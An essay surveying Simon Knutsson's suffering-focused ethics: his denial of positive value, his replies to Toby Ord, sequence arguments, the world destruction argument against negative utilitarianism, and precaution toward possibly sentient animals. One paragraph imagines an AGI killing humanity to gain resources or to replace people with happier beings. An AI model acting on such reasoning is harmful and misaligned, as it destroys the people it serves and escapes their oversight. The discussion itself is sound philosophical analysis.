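# Simon Knutsson on negative utilitarianism and the world destruction argument

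## Knutsson's career and his case for giving suffering priority

Simon Knutsson is a Swedish philosopher who argues that reducing severe suffering should be the first priority in ethics. His best-known paper addresses the standard objection to negative utilitarianism, which is roughly the theory that only reducing suffering counts. According to the objection, anyone who accepts the theory ought to want the world destroyed. Knutsson replies that the objection counts at least as strongly against traditional utilitarianism. He adopts no overarching moral theory himself, including negative utilitarianism. Much of his writing is about the more basic question of whether anything is good in a sense that could make up for suffering.

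Knutsson has worked in charity research, politics, business and philosophy. He holds master's degrees in economics and philosophy and worked as an analyst at GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which does similar work for animal charities, and led Djurens parti, the Swedish party for animals. He also worked for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which researched risks of vast future suffering, but later broke with it. He then moved into academic philosophy at Stockholm University, which lists Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist as his doctoral supervisors. He says he is still finishing the doctorate. He works part-time for the Center for Reducing Suffering and has recently also done some carpentry, painting and warehouse work.

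### The theories in dispute

Knutsson defines traditional utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to a greater sum of positive minus negative well-being. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so an act is right if and only if no alternative would leave a smaller sum of it. Suppose a festival would delight a million people and give one of them a headache that nobody would otherwise have had. The festival may well be right under traditional utilitarianism, but it is wrong under negative utilitarianism unless it also spares people some boredom or loneliness, as it would in practice.

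Suffering-focused ethics is the wider family. Knutsson and his colleague Magnus Vinding, in their 2024 *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, describe its members as views that give "a foremost priority to the reduction of suffering". One need not be a utilitarian to hold such a view. Some members of the family include lexical priority, the idea that certain bads outweigh any amount of certain lesser bads, or any amount of goods. (The word comes from dictionaries, where the first letter settles the order before the second gets a look.)

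### The denial of positive value

In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) denies that anything has positive value, meaning value for its own sake that is above neutral and is more than the removal of something bad. He therefore goes further than the many people who think suffering matters more than happiness but still count happiness for something. On his view, adding happy beings to a barren planet would not improve it, and an empty world is the best possible one. He still thinks we should make people happier, by which he means reducing problems such as aches, boredom, loneliness and feeling unappreciated.

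Knutsson makes his fullest argument about experience in a draft called *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling* (Knutsson 2022). He calls an experience undisturbed if it contains none of more than a hundred unpleasant feelings, from agony and grief to restlessness, effort and the sense that something ought to be better. He claims that no experience feels better than an undisturbed one. Epicurus held a similar view, and Schopenhauer thought of pleasure as relief at the removal of pain.

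Part of Knutsson's evidence comes from introspection. He always finds some disturbance in his experience, such as somewhat uncomfortable pressure on the soles of his feet when he stands, as well as boredom, resistance, or serious discontent with some aspect of the world. He cannot think of any experience he has had that was free of such disturbances, though he considers his life normal. He also finds nothing positive in the experiences that other people call pleasurable. When he feels better, it is because something has stopped bothering him. On more theoretical grounds, he argues that people's wish to escape boredom and frustration can explain their behaviour without any desire for positive feelings, and that a world with disturbed and undisturbed experiences is simpler than one with negative, neutral and positive ones. He also cannot make sense of the idea that an experience could be better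 than one completely free of flaws.

That last reason also explains how he uses words like "pleasant" and "good". He accepts comparisons, such as that recovery feels better than stomach flu, or that a world with suffering is worse than an empty one. He would not call the empty world good, because that would put it on the positive side of some zero point. Knutsson draws here on John Broome, a philosopher trained in economics, who held that there is nothing more to goodness than betterness. I think any such argument from comparatives only partly supports his case, because one can ask in purely comparative terms whether some experience feels better than an undisturbed one, and the answer could be yes.

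Some people say that chocolate or music has plainly taken them above neutral. Knutsson argues that they have to establish both that the experience they use as a baseline was really undisturbed and that the other one felt better. On the first point, he lists ways of overlooking a disturbance that one does feel. For example, people get used to persistent tension, and they may feel anxious without noticing it. Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher, told him that he always notices some disturbance when he attends to his experience, even while meditating, and Knutsson doubts that less practised people are so much freer of it. Another of his informants reports sometimes noticing none. On the second point, Knutsson suggests that pleasures normally make us feel better by removing disturbances, so we come to expect a further improvement even when there are none left to remove. Thisdell has also taken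 5-MeO-DMT, a drug reputed to produce some of the best feelings known, and says it felt no better than the closest he has come to undisturbedness. In an earlier sketch, *Epicurean ideas about pleasure, pain, good and bad*, Knutsson (2019) treated music, gardening and conversation with friends in the same way. He proposed that they are better than more excited pleasures because they are tranquil, whereas the excited ones come with stress or dissatisfaction.

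Relying on introspection is awkward for both sides, but perhaps more so for Knutsson. To support reports of disturbance, he cites the principle that we should give much more weight to people's affirmations of an experience than to their denials. But people who report positively good feelings are affirming an experience that Knutsson denies they have.

The strongest objection to his claim, which two correspondents put to him independently, works even if everyone always feels some disturbance and careful introspection misses the subtle ones. Disturbances that we cannot find when we look for them presumably do not make us feel much worse, so on his view a calm moment in which one finds nothing wrong should be close to the best one can feel. Yet some experiences seem to feel far better than that. To answer the objection, one has to hold either that the hidden disturbances are large or that these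 experiences only seem far better. Knutsson has some support for the first answer, since he thinks that considerable anxiety can go unnoticed. But the more introspection can miss, the less weight we can give to his finding nothing positive when he introspects.

Two people could have the same feeling and disagree about whether it is unpleasant, and Knutsson concedes that he cannot show that his own notion of unpleasantness is the correct one. He says he aims only to show that the idea is "not so easily refuted". He also admits that the direct case for his general moral outlook, as for any moral view he knows, soon comes down to what one finds reasonable.

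### A moral view with little theory

Knutsson's case for giving suffering priority does not depend on denying positive value, which he lists among the "less essential" parts of his outlook. The basics are that one should focus on reducing severe suffering and behave well, and people who believe in positive happiness can accept several of his arguments for the first. Some of those who have suffered terribly hold that no good could outweigh it and that they would never consent to it for any reward. Like Vinding, Knutsson thinks we should side with them and not imply that they are wrong. He also thinks that neglecting someone's suffering in order to create happiness elsewhere shows a lack of concern for that person. He endorses what the philosopher Clark Wolf called the Misery Principle, according to which, when people are badly off, we should improve their situation, not bring more happy people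 into the world to counterbalance it.

A critic can ask why the judgement of people who think nothing could outweigh their suffering should settle the matter, when others who have suffered judge that it was worth it. Knutsson's best answer is probably that people who did not and would not consent to their suffering have a special claim on us. That is plausible, but it is a moral judgement close to the one he wants to support.

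Knutsson considers the second basic, how one should be, as fundamental to morality as anything. He asks us to imagine people who always act perfectly but have sadistic desires and would harm others severely if they got the chance. He thinks they would be morally better without those desires, even if they acted the same. A consequentialist, for whom only outcomes ultimately matter, might answer that kind motives tend to have good effects. Knutsson finds this link too accidental, since it is easy to imagine realistic situations in which manipulative or callous people produce the best outcomes, and he thinks one should be considerate and honest even then.

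Unlike negative utilitarians, Knutsson says that a manipulative act may well be wrong even if it would reduce slightly more suffering than an honest one. He also wants to reduce some things other than suffering for their own sake, including humiliation, ruined life projects and the ignoring of harm, although he ranks them far below extreme suffering. He offers no formula for weighing these considerations. He thinks the balance depends on the case, and he rejects any ranking in which one principle always overrides the others. He complains that large theories lead people to accept monstrous conclusions on the ground that every theory has some, or to hesitate over plain questions because they cannot calculate the consequences.

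Knutsson counts it as an advantage that his view lacks implausible implications, and says one reason is that it has no central principle to derive them from. This is a real advantage, but a view without a criterion also gives critics less to test and offers less guidance in hard cases, where preventing a good deal of suffering would require a serious breach of good conduct. He also keeps some sweeping general claims, and many people will find the one about the empty world implausible.

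### The exchange with Toby Ord

Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In 2013 he noticed that some of his friends in the movement called themselves negative utilitarians. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, tried to talk them out of it. He uses the name for a whole range of theories and has an objection to each:

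- On the absolute version only suffering counts, as in the definition above. Ord imagines a joyful utopia without any suffering, whose people are about to lose all their joys except muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would be indifferent.
- On the lexical version happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering, however small. If one inhabitant of the utopia were to prick a thumb on a rose thorn, it would be right to give up all that joy to prevent the prick.
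- On the lexical threshold version happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but there is some amount of suffering that it can never outweigh. Ord argues that this requires a strange jump somewhere between agony and a pinprick.
- On the weak version enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering gets extra weight. Ord asks what "extra" could mean when there is no natural unit for measuring both.

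He has no quarrel with traditional utilitarians who concentrate on suffering because that is often the most effective way to help.

Ord directs his main argument against all four versions. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where a unit measures how much something adds to or takes from a person's own well-being. Everyone would gain. But if suffering has ten times the moral weight of happiness, the trade's moral value is 10 minus 50, so the theory would require us to prevent it and make everyone worse off. Ord thinks people make such trades daily, when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time.

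Knutsson (2016) published a long reply on his website, but it does not discuss the utopia or the thorn. His later writing suggests he could say that people left with only muzak would be bored and full of longing, and that if they felt no disturbance at all, nothing of value would be lost. He answers the question about units by saying that traditional utilitarians have the same problem, since they also need a common scale to say that happiness and suffering count equally.

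Knutsson responds at greater length to Ord's main argument. He says that Ord's everyday examples are hardly trades of suffering for happiness, because exercise prevents health problems and leaving a film halfway is frustrating. A clearer case would be someone who takes part in a medical trial, is ill for a day, and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. If some negative utilitarians have to call that imprudent, he finds the verdict reasonable. This addresses the examples but not the structure of the argument, to which he offers two possible replies. The first is that suffering is worse *for the individual* than happiness is good for the individual, by the same factor as it is morally worse, so the trade was never in anyone's interest. The second is that there is no value for an individual beyond the facts about people's minds and what we morally ought to do about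 them.

Both moves are logically valid. The first is harder to accept, because it implies that people who think a trade was worth it are mistaken about their own lives. Ord anticipated a version of it, objecting that to say happiness adds nothing to well-being would be "a crazy view about what is good for someone". Knutsson now believes something very close to this, so their disagreement on this point again depends on what introspection shows. A later essay, *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*, defends Ord's argument on the ground that negative utilitarianism misidentifies what is valuable.

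Ord also claims that negative utilitarianism has alarming practical implications besides destroying the world, namely that one's mother's death would be "astoundingly good" and that health policy should copy failed states such as North Korea. Knutsson replies that a death could at most be less bad than continued life, since nothing is good on the strict theory. He adds that even counting only the negative, he would call his own mother's well-being moderately bad. He also asks how Ord calculates that making Swedish health care more like North Korea's would reduce suffering, and here he seems right. His reply about the mother is partly about wording, and Ord can still object that the strict theory gives no weight to whatever she enjoys.

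Finally, Ord and Knutsson disagree about how much support negative utilitarianism has had among philosophers. Ord wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, it had "never been supported by any mainstream philosopher, living or dead". Knutsson lists several philosophers in reply. Thomas Metzinger proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism", Clark Wolf defended a negative principle for choices about population, J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Arrhenius and Bykvist, later Knutsson's supervisors, counted themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". Since Ord's own definition includes the weak version, the list refutes his claim, but it is much weaker evidence of support for the strict theory. Watkins counted things other than suffering as bad, and Arrhenius and Bykvist wanted only to give unhappiness greater weight. Arrhenius and Bykvist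 also endorsed the world destruction objection to negative utilitarianism, as Knutsson (2019) notes in his paper on that argument.

### Lexical priority and the sequence argument

Ord's objection to thresholds is one of a group that philosophers call sequence arguments, and Knutsson has done more technical work on these than on anything else discussed here. They bear on his own views. Although he does not rank moral principles lexically, he finds it plausible that some torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, and that some forms of torture are too bad for any amount of any good to counterbalance.

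A series of ten pains, each lasting an hour, can run from torture to a mild headache, with each pain only slightly milder than the one before. It seems that adding people can always make up for a slight drop in severity. So one person in the first pain is less bad than a hundred people in the second, which is less bad than ten thousand in the third, and so on. After nine steps, there are 100⁹, or a quintillion, people with mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from step to step, their headaches are together worse than the torture. The same reasoning works for any starting number of torture victims. Someone who thinks that enough torture is worse than any number of headaches therefore has to reject a step and accept that a certain amount of one pain is worse than *any* amount of a pain that is barely milder. An online essay, *Against negative utilitarianism*,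 makes the point with scalding water that gradually cools until it is a slight inconvenience.

Knutsson gave Ord three answers in 2016. First, the claim that no number of headaches is as bad as torture doesn't imply that torture is "infinitely" worse. Second, the boundary need not be sharp, just as no single hair separates bald people from everyone else. Third, the value of happiness might have a cap. If all possible happiness is worth at most 1 million units, it can outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but never suffering of 2 million. The cap avoids any jump in the scale of suffering, but it is close to an option that Ord had already listed and found unintuitive. On that option, there is some tiny improvement that no amount of extra happiness could bring about.

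In *Value lexicality*, an essay from the same year, Knutsson (2016) adds that the argument assumes we can always rank two amounts of pain. Without that assumption, it implies only that, for some pair of neighbouring pains, there is an amount of the worse pain that no amount of the milder one is *worse than*. This is easier to accept, since the two amounts might not be comparable.

Knutsson's most developed answer, in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (2021), uses a logic in which a value statement can be true to any degree between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). One pain is lexically worse than another if some amount of it is worse than any amount of the other. In ordinary logic, this relation either holds or does not hold between neighbouring pains in a sequence, so it must begin at some step. If it can hold to a degree, it can build up gradually along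 the sequence.

Whether that helps depends on what transitivity becomes. Write *v* for the degree to which a statement is true. One strong version of transitivity says that "a is at least as bad as c" is at least as true as the less true of the two links leading to it:

min(*v*(a is at least as bad as b), *v*(b is at least as bad as c)) ≤ *v*(a is at least as bad as c)

A weaker version asks only for this:

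*v*(a is at least as bad as b) + *v*(b is at least as bad as c) − 1 ≤ *v*(a is at least as bad as c)

Knutsson constructs an example with three bads. It is true to degree 0.7 that the first is lexically worse than the third, but only to degree 0.5 that the first is lexically worse than the second, or the second than the third. It is then true to about 0.5 that a large enough number of the third bad is at least as bad as the second, and to about 0.5 that enough of the second is at least as bad as the first. But it is true only to about 0.3 that enough of the third is at least as bad as the first. This is consistent with the weaker version, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 is 0, which is less than 0.3. It violates the strong version, because 0.5 is more than 0.3.

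The same arithmetic applies to the ten pains. Under the weaker version, the degrees for the nine pairs of neighbours need only add up to at least the degree for the two ends. It can therefore be completely true that torture is lexically worse than a mild headache, even if the corresponding claim is true only to degree one ninth for each pair of neighbours. No step then stands out as the point where the jump occurs. Similarly, *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) gives concrete examples of how extreme suffering could have lexical priority while avoiding some of the usual objections.

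If an opponent insists on the strong version, the sequence argument works, because a degree of 0.7 between the ends requires at least 0.7 between some pair of neighbours. But Knutsson gives a counterexample to the strong version. Suppose it is true to degree 0.25 that 100 migraines are at least as bad as 100 burns, and true to the same degree that 100 burns are at least as bad as 101 migraines. The strong version then implies that it is true to at least degree 0.25 that 100 migraines are at least as bad as 101 migraines, which should be plainly false. The opponent could instead use a rule that applies only between different kinds of bads, and Knutsson allows that one such rule, of intermediate strength, might be acceptable. With that rule, the argument works against anyone who holds that the lexical claim is completely true, but it need not work in the same way against someone who holds it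 true to degree 0.95. Knutsson leaves open whether some pair of neighbours would still get a counterintuitively high figure in that case. He calls his results "partly good news and partly bad news" for views like his.

The paper does not settle what it means for a value claim to be true to degree 0.7. In 2023 Knutsson said he would read such figures as degrees of agreement. Someone choosing between sparing one person an hour of torture and sparing a quintillion people a headache would still need a way to turn a degree of agreement into a decision.

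## Whether negative utilitarianism would have us destroy the world

Philosophers' most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it makes it right to kill everyone. If only suffering counts, and someone could painlessly end all sentient life for good, no other act would leave less suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that traditional utilitarianism does no better, but he does not try to show that negative utilitarianism escapes the objection. He posted a draft online in 2017 (Knutsson 2017), and *Inquiry* published the paper online in August 2019 and in an issue in 2021.

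### From Hedenius to Ord

The earliest version of the argument that Knutsson cites comes from Ingemar Hedenius, a Swedish philosopher and public debater who was worried about his own view. Hedenius was a utilitarian in a broad sense, who valued friendship, knowledge and beauty as well as pleasure. In 1955 he added what he called the norm of the weight of evil, which says that no amount of good can outweigh certain evils, such as a child being slowly tormented to death. Since such things happen, he concluded that human life as a whole is bad. According to Petersson's *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* (2009), Hedenius also held that one ought to abolish a bad thing if one can do so without making the rest of the universe worse, and he thought a universe without people would be neither good nor bad. It followed from these views that anyone who could kill humanity quickly enough should do it.

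Hedenius could hardly imagine a more absurd conclusion, so he kept his pessimism and changed his moral theory. He first gave past evils less weight than present ones. Any verdict on life then depends on when one makes it, and he inferred that nobody has the right to impose one on later generations. This response is weak, because killing could only prevent future suffering, and because it defers to people who would never exist if he acted on the conclusion. In 1982 he declared that the rule about abolishing bad things does not apply to life as a whole. According to Petersson, he justified this by saying that we cannot endure applying such principles consistently.

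In 1978, the Stockholm philosopher Lars Bergström had offered another reply, arguing that people could still bring about a future with more good than evil and should do that instead of ending humanity. When Knutsson interviewed him in 2019, Bergström conceded that this reply works only for many people acting together. Hedenius could not make the future good on his own, so under his principles he should still have ended humanity if he could.

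The first English version of the argument appeared in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a reply to Karl Popper, who had proposed that we aim at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and under negative utilitarianism the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". He thought ordinary utilitarians could explain why the act is wicked by pointing to the happiness in the lives it destroys. According to Ord, Popper replied that he had meant only a rule of thumb for public policy.

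Strictly speaking, Smart's conclusion does not follow, because his argument leaves out other sentient beings, whose suffering might continue or grow without us. Andreas Mogensen cites Knutsson for this point in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Smart should have written about the extinction of every being that can fare well or badly. He came close when he called the world-exploder the saviour of "the animals too".

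Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, repeated the objection, and several other philosophers endorsed it. In 2013 Ord wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". Knutsson thinks such phrases have done much of the damage to negative utilitarianism by making its supporters look like dangerous fanatics. He therefore concentrates on the act of killing everyone and largely sets aside whether the theory gives suffering too much weight in general.

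Traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection, the replacement argument. According to this argument, a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, reported that many philosophers had rejected the theory partly because of this argument, but Knutsson says the academic literature has barely mentioned it since.

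### The five cases

Knutsson calls any objection of this type an elimination argument and collects five from other writers. Two of them target negative utilitarianism:

- **Elimination:** Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. Negative utilitarianism implies that this would be right.
- **Paradise with Suffering:** The world has become a paradise but would still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in it, instantly and painlessly.

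The other three target traditional utilitarianism:

- **Traditional Utilitarian Elimination:** The future will contain more negative than positive well-being if humans or other sentient beings survive. Traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill them painlessly.
- **Suboptimal Earth:** Someone can kill everyone and put new beings in their place, such as sentient machines, which would make the future sum of well-being at least slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right.
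- **Suboptimal Paradise:** The world has become a paradise without any suffering, and someone can kill its inhabitants and put beings in their place whose total well-being would be slightly greater. A traditional utilitarian would have to call this right.

The last two cases show that a traditional utilitarian could favour killing everyone even if everyone is happy. J. J. C. Smart, by contrast, thought only a pessimist like Schopenhauer could be both a traditional utilitarian and a world-exploder.

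Suppose that Earth's future, if nobody interferes, will contain 100 units of positive and 40 units of negative well-being. Someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings whose future will contain 300 positive and 90 negative units, or kill everyone and leave nothing behind.

| Option | Positive | Negative | Positive minus negative | Traditional ranking | Negative ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
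| Earth continues | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Kill and replace | 300 | 90 | 210 | 1st | 3rd |
| Kill without replacing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3rd | 1st |

The two theories rank the options in opposite orders. If the only choice is between letting Earth continue and killing and replacing everyone, traditional utilitarianism requires the killing, while negative utilitarianism forbids it because it would raise suffering from 40 to 90.

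The paradise without suffering is a problem for both theories, although Knutsson lists it only against traditional utilitarianism. There would be no suffering whether everyone in such a paradise was painlessly killed or spared, so both acts are right according to negative utilitarianism. It therefore permits killing these people for no gain, whereas traditional utilitarianism requires killing them for a small gain.

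### Whether the killing is less objectionable than it looks

Utilitarians have long had to answer objections based on smaller cases, such as the doctor who could kill one patient and give her organs to five others. Knutsson takes three of their usual replies and asks whether any helps traditional utilitarians more than negative ones. One reply is that the killing would not be so objectionable.

Traditional utilitarians might say that their theory at least permits killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson answers that negative utilitarianism does not always permit it either, as the example shows, and that "fewer" is too unclear unless one explains how to count possible situations. But one can sometimes compare the theories without counting. If the only choice is between letting the world continue and painlessly ending all sentient life for good, negative utilitarianism always permits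 ending it, whereas traditional utilitarianism does so only if the future would contain at least as much negative as positive well-being. Negative utilitarianism is therefore more permissive in this case, which fits Mogensen's more careful statement of the objection, that negative utilitarianism makes the desirability of extinction "easier to derive than it intuitively ought to be".

Neither theory is always more permissive about replacement. If the new beings would have only 20 units of positive and 10 of negative well-being, negative utilitarians would favour the killing because suffering would fall from 40 to 10, while traditional utilitarians would oppose it because net well-being would fall from 60 to 10. Knutsson's case for parity therefore has to depend mainly on how objectionable the killings are.

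He argues that losing what exists on Earth would not be much of a loss, because sentient beings fare terribly overall. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks human lives are much worse than most people believe. He also cites two experts, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which Norwood rated 3 and Shields −8. Many wild species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. If all this makes total welfare negative, and it will stay that way, traditional utilitarians should want to end the world too. This supports parity between the two views, but gives negative utilitarianism no advantage.

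Visions of the future do not favour either theory much. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written warmly about happier beings replacing humanity, and imagines a starry sky in which each light is "a blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not proposed killing anyone to bring this about. Negative utilitarians can reply by describing the torture that the future may contain.

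Knutsson's best argument is probably that killing is easier to justify when it prevents something bad than when it creates happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal, shooting someone who is about to commit murder, and killing in war to prevent more violence. A negative utilitarian can likewise say that killing everyone is regrettable but the lesser evil, whereas creating more happiness does not seem a good enough reason to do it.

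Traditional utilitarians can answer that failing to create the extra happiness is the greater evil, since it leaves a smaller sum of well-being. If "evil" covers only suffering, the argument already assumes that suffering has priority. Knutsson anticipates this answer and relies on his examples, which have some intuitive force. But putting down an animal spares that same animal suffering, and the would-be murderer threatens others. Most people the world-exploder would kill are not threats, and many want to live. The doctor who kills one patient to save five also kills to prevent harm, and that seems wrong. Knutsson's examples help even less in Paradise with Suffering, where the killer ends countless contented lives to spare someone a brief ache. That seems about as bad as killing everyone in the other paradise for slightly more happiness.

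People who share Knutsson's doubt that positive well-being exists will see no gain in replacement that could justify the killing. But they already have a reason to reject traditional utilitarianism, so they don't need the parity argument.

One could also dismiss our horror at these cases as unreliable. Knutsson discussed this response in a section he cut from the published paper. Tännsjö thinks the doctor should kill the patient, and he attributes our resistance to an evolved reluctance to kill with physical force. Knutsson knew of no argument that would discredit our intuitions about one kind of elimination more than the other. If we cannot grasp how happy our replacements would be, we also cannot grasp how much suffering there would be if we survived.

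### Whether killing everyone could ever be the best act

Utilitarians can also reply that killing everyone will probably never be the best act in real life. Knutsson asks how likely it is that anyone will ever be in a situation where killing everyone is both possible and optimal. He guesses that this is about equally likely on the two theories, but he argues only that it isn't obviously more likely on one than on the other.

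Negative utilitarians have several reasons to think that extinction might increase suffering. If only humans died, there would be more room for suffering wild animals, and nobody would be left who might one day help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again and might eventually spread through space. Humans who survived might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or cause less of it than the aliens who would otherwise settle the same regions. Knutsson takes several of these points from Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering. He also gives reasons to think that extinction might reduce suffering. It would stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth, and the planet might become uninhabitable before another civilisation evolved. These arguments are speculative and don't clearly show whether extinction would increase or reduce suffering.

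The case for cooperation is less speculative. Compromise makes both negative and traditional utilitarians more likely to achieve their most important goals, so both have strong tactical reasons to accommodate what other people value, and killing everyone would be an extreme failure to do that.

Knutsson adds a less familiar argument, based on work by Caspar Oesterheld. The universe is probably very large, so it may contain many agents who reason in similar ways but have different values. A person's decision to override everyone else's wishes would be evidence that some of those agents will do the same, perhaps in ways that the person would hate. On some theories of rational choice, this counts against the killing even though the killing would not affect those agents. On other theories, only an act's effects matter, so not everyone will accept the argument, but it seems to help both kinds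 of utilitarian equally.

Knutsson questions whether replacement is more far-fetched than extinction because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines roughly as AI with at least human-level intelligence in a wide range of areas. An AGI that killed humanity might expand beyond Earth to get resources for its goals and create far more sentient beings in the process. This could greatly increase suffering, so negative utilitarians should fear this kind of extinction. An AGI with traditional utilitarian values might kill humans because they were in its way, or to use their matter to create happier beings. However, an attempt to bring this about could fail and prevent vast amounts of well-being, or even cause vast suffering. Knutsson thinks traditional utilitarians would plausibly do best with a careful and peaceful approach to AGI.

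This makes replacement easier to imagine, but it could still be less likely in practice than Knutsson guesses. The killer would need good reason to believe that the new beings would be sentient and happy, and that killing everyone would lead to a better result than any peaceful alternative. With a whole universe available, one could create happy beings elsewhere and leave Earth to its inhabitants, giving up only a tiny proportion of the possible happiness. A strict traditional utilitarian would still have to count that loss, but the risk of failure or conflict would usually outweigh it. A negative utilitarian would need to be confident that no comparable suffering would arise after everyone was dead. It is hard to say which condition is less likely to hold, so Knutsson is right that anyone who claims an advantage for traditional utilitarianism here needs to argue for it.

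### Whether good utilitarians would train themselves not to do it

R. M. Hare and other utilitarians have argued that we usually get better results by developing good character and internalising rules, including rules against killing, than by calculating the consequences of each act. Someone with that character and those rules would presumably refuse to kill everyone.

Knutsson does not think this reply answers the objection. The refusal could still be wrong, because the theory still judges acts by their results. The best dispositions also vary from person to person, and it might be best for some political leader to be willing to kill everyone in special circumstances. If utilitarians should ever calculate, they should presumably do so when the stakes are this high. In any case, the reply is equally available to both theories, because people will be less willing to cooperate with someone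 they sense is open to killing everyone, whether that person wants to reduce suffering or increase happiness.

*Varieties of minimalist moral views* makes a similar defence of views on which outcomes can only be more or less bad. According to a summary of the essay, rule-based versions would oppose allowing murder because it risks escalating conflict, and versions that combine an ultimate standard with everyday heuristics would recommend respecting rights and cooperating. This is sensible advice for real life, but it does not help with Smart's ruler, whose weapon would leave nobody to escalate a conflict and, as Smart put it, "no long run to worry about".

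### Views that escape both objections

Even if Knutsson is right about all three replies, he has shown only that the two theories are about equally vulnerable, so someone could accept his argument and reject both. He expects a similar result for prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. He also extends the argument to a theory that values beauty and requires courage, since a courageous person could replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one, but that theory has no rule against killing. A theory that gives people a right not to be killed can forbid both elimination and replacement. In the interview with Bergström, Knutsson mentioned moral rules against violence as a reply to the world destruction argument. Bergström, who no longer considered himself a utilitarian, agreed but pointed out that Hedenius had seen the argument as a problem for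 utilitarianism.

A rule against killing does not settle which outcome would be better. If a natural event painlessly ended all sentient life, negative utilitarians would have to call this better than any future with suffering in it. Traditional utilitarians would have to say the same of an event that replaced us with happier beings. Many people would find that easier to accept, because much of what seems horrible about replacement is the killing, whereas an empty world seems terrible to them even if nobody was killed. Knutsson's focus on killing therefore makes the two theories look more alike than they otherwise would. He can reply that an empty world lacks nothing of positive value, but then he is relying on his view of happiness rather than on the similarity between the two theories.

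In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid the duty to end all sentient life by replacing negative utilitarianism's hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs.

Some traditional utilitarians accept replacement. When Richard Ngo (2019) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum about it in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, several said they would accept the conclusion. Their position is consistent, but if they dismiss the intuition that killing and replacing everyone would be wrong, they need a further reason to rely on a similar intuition against negative utilitarianism.

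## How Knutsson weighs uncertain sentience, extinction and vast future suffering

When Knutsson writes about real risks, he asks what a decent person would pay attention to and when it is acceptable to put others at risk, rather than applying either kind of utilitarianism. He and Christian Munthe, a philosopher in Gothenburg, took up the first question in a paper about animals that may or may not be able to suffer.

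### Animals that may be able to suffer

Many writers argue that we should change how we treat fish, crustaceans, snails and insects just because they might be sentient. Some proposals are modest, such as making the animals insensible before potentially painful research. Tomasik has gone much further, recommending gravel lawns, less driving on wet roads and less walking on grass.

Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, accept that science gives us reason to take the possibility of animal sentience seriously, but they doubt that it settles what to do in the harder cases. Even if insects can suffer, nobody knows how badly, or whether an ant's suffering should count as much as an elephant's. There may be 10¹⁸ insects alive at any time, but on some moral views numbers don't matter. Sparing insects from insecticide changes their populations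 in ways that could increase suffering overall, so Tomasik recommends killing them less painfully. Time and money spent on precaution could also go to helping animals that clearly can suffer.

Knutsson and Munthe think we should protect animals that might be sentient when doing so requires little sacrifice. For example, Jeffrey Lockwood had his students anaesthetise insects before experiments, which took a few extra minutes. Similarly, someone buying a tie should arguably choose a synthetic one over silk.

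For the other cases, Knutsson and Munthe turn to character. If there are scientific reasons to believe that certain beings can have morally relevant negative experiences, a decent person will tend to notice those beings and consider their possible interests. There are such reasons for certain fish and invertebrates, and people sometimes affect these animals, so a decent person would sometimes have to take them into account. On a walk in the forest, she would be aware that she might be stepping on sentient animals, and this would play some part in her decisions. Knutsson and Munthe leave open whether she should stay at home.

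This approach lets Knutsson and Munthe say something about many situations in which nobody can work out the best act. Aristotelians, followers of Hume and consequentialists could all accept it. But it doesn't give specific guidance. Two people could both take insects seriously, and one might spray the lawn while the other covers it with gravel. Attention to some beings also leaves less for others, as Knutsson and Munthe recognise when they discuss acts. Someone deciding how much thought to give to ants when people around her need help still has to judge how likely the ants are to suffer, and how badly.

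Lawmakers, however attentive, need a more definite answer because a law must either include a group of animals or leave it out. *Animal sentience*, which cites Knutsson and Munthe on precaution, discusses whether animal welfare law should protect decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters. People farm at least 250 billion of them a year, and practices such as live boiling probably cause great suffering if the animals are sentient.

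### When it is wrong to put others at risk

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), Knutsson discusses illness, extinction and vast future suffering together because reducing one risk can increase another. He draws on Munthe and on Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk.

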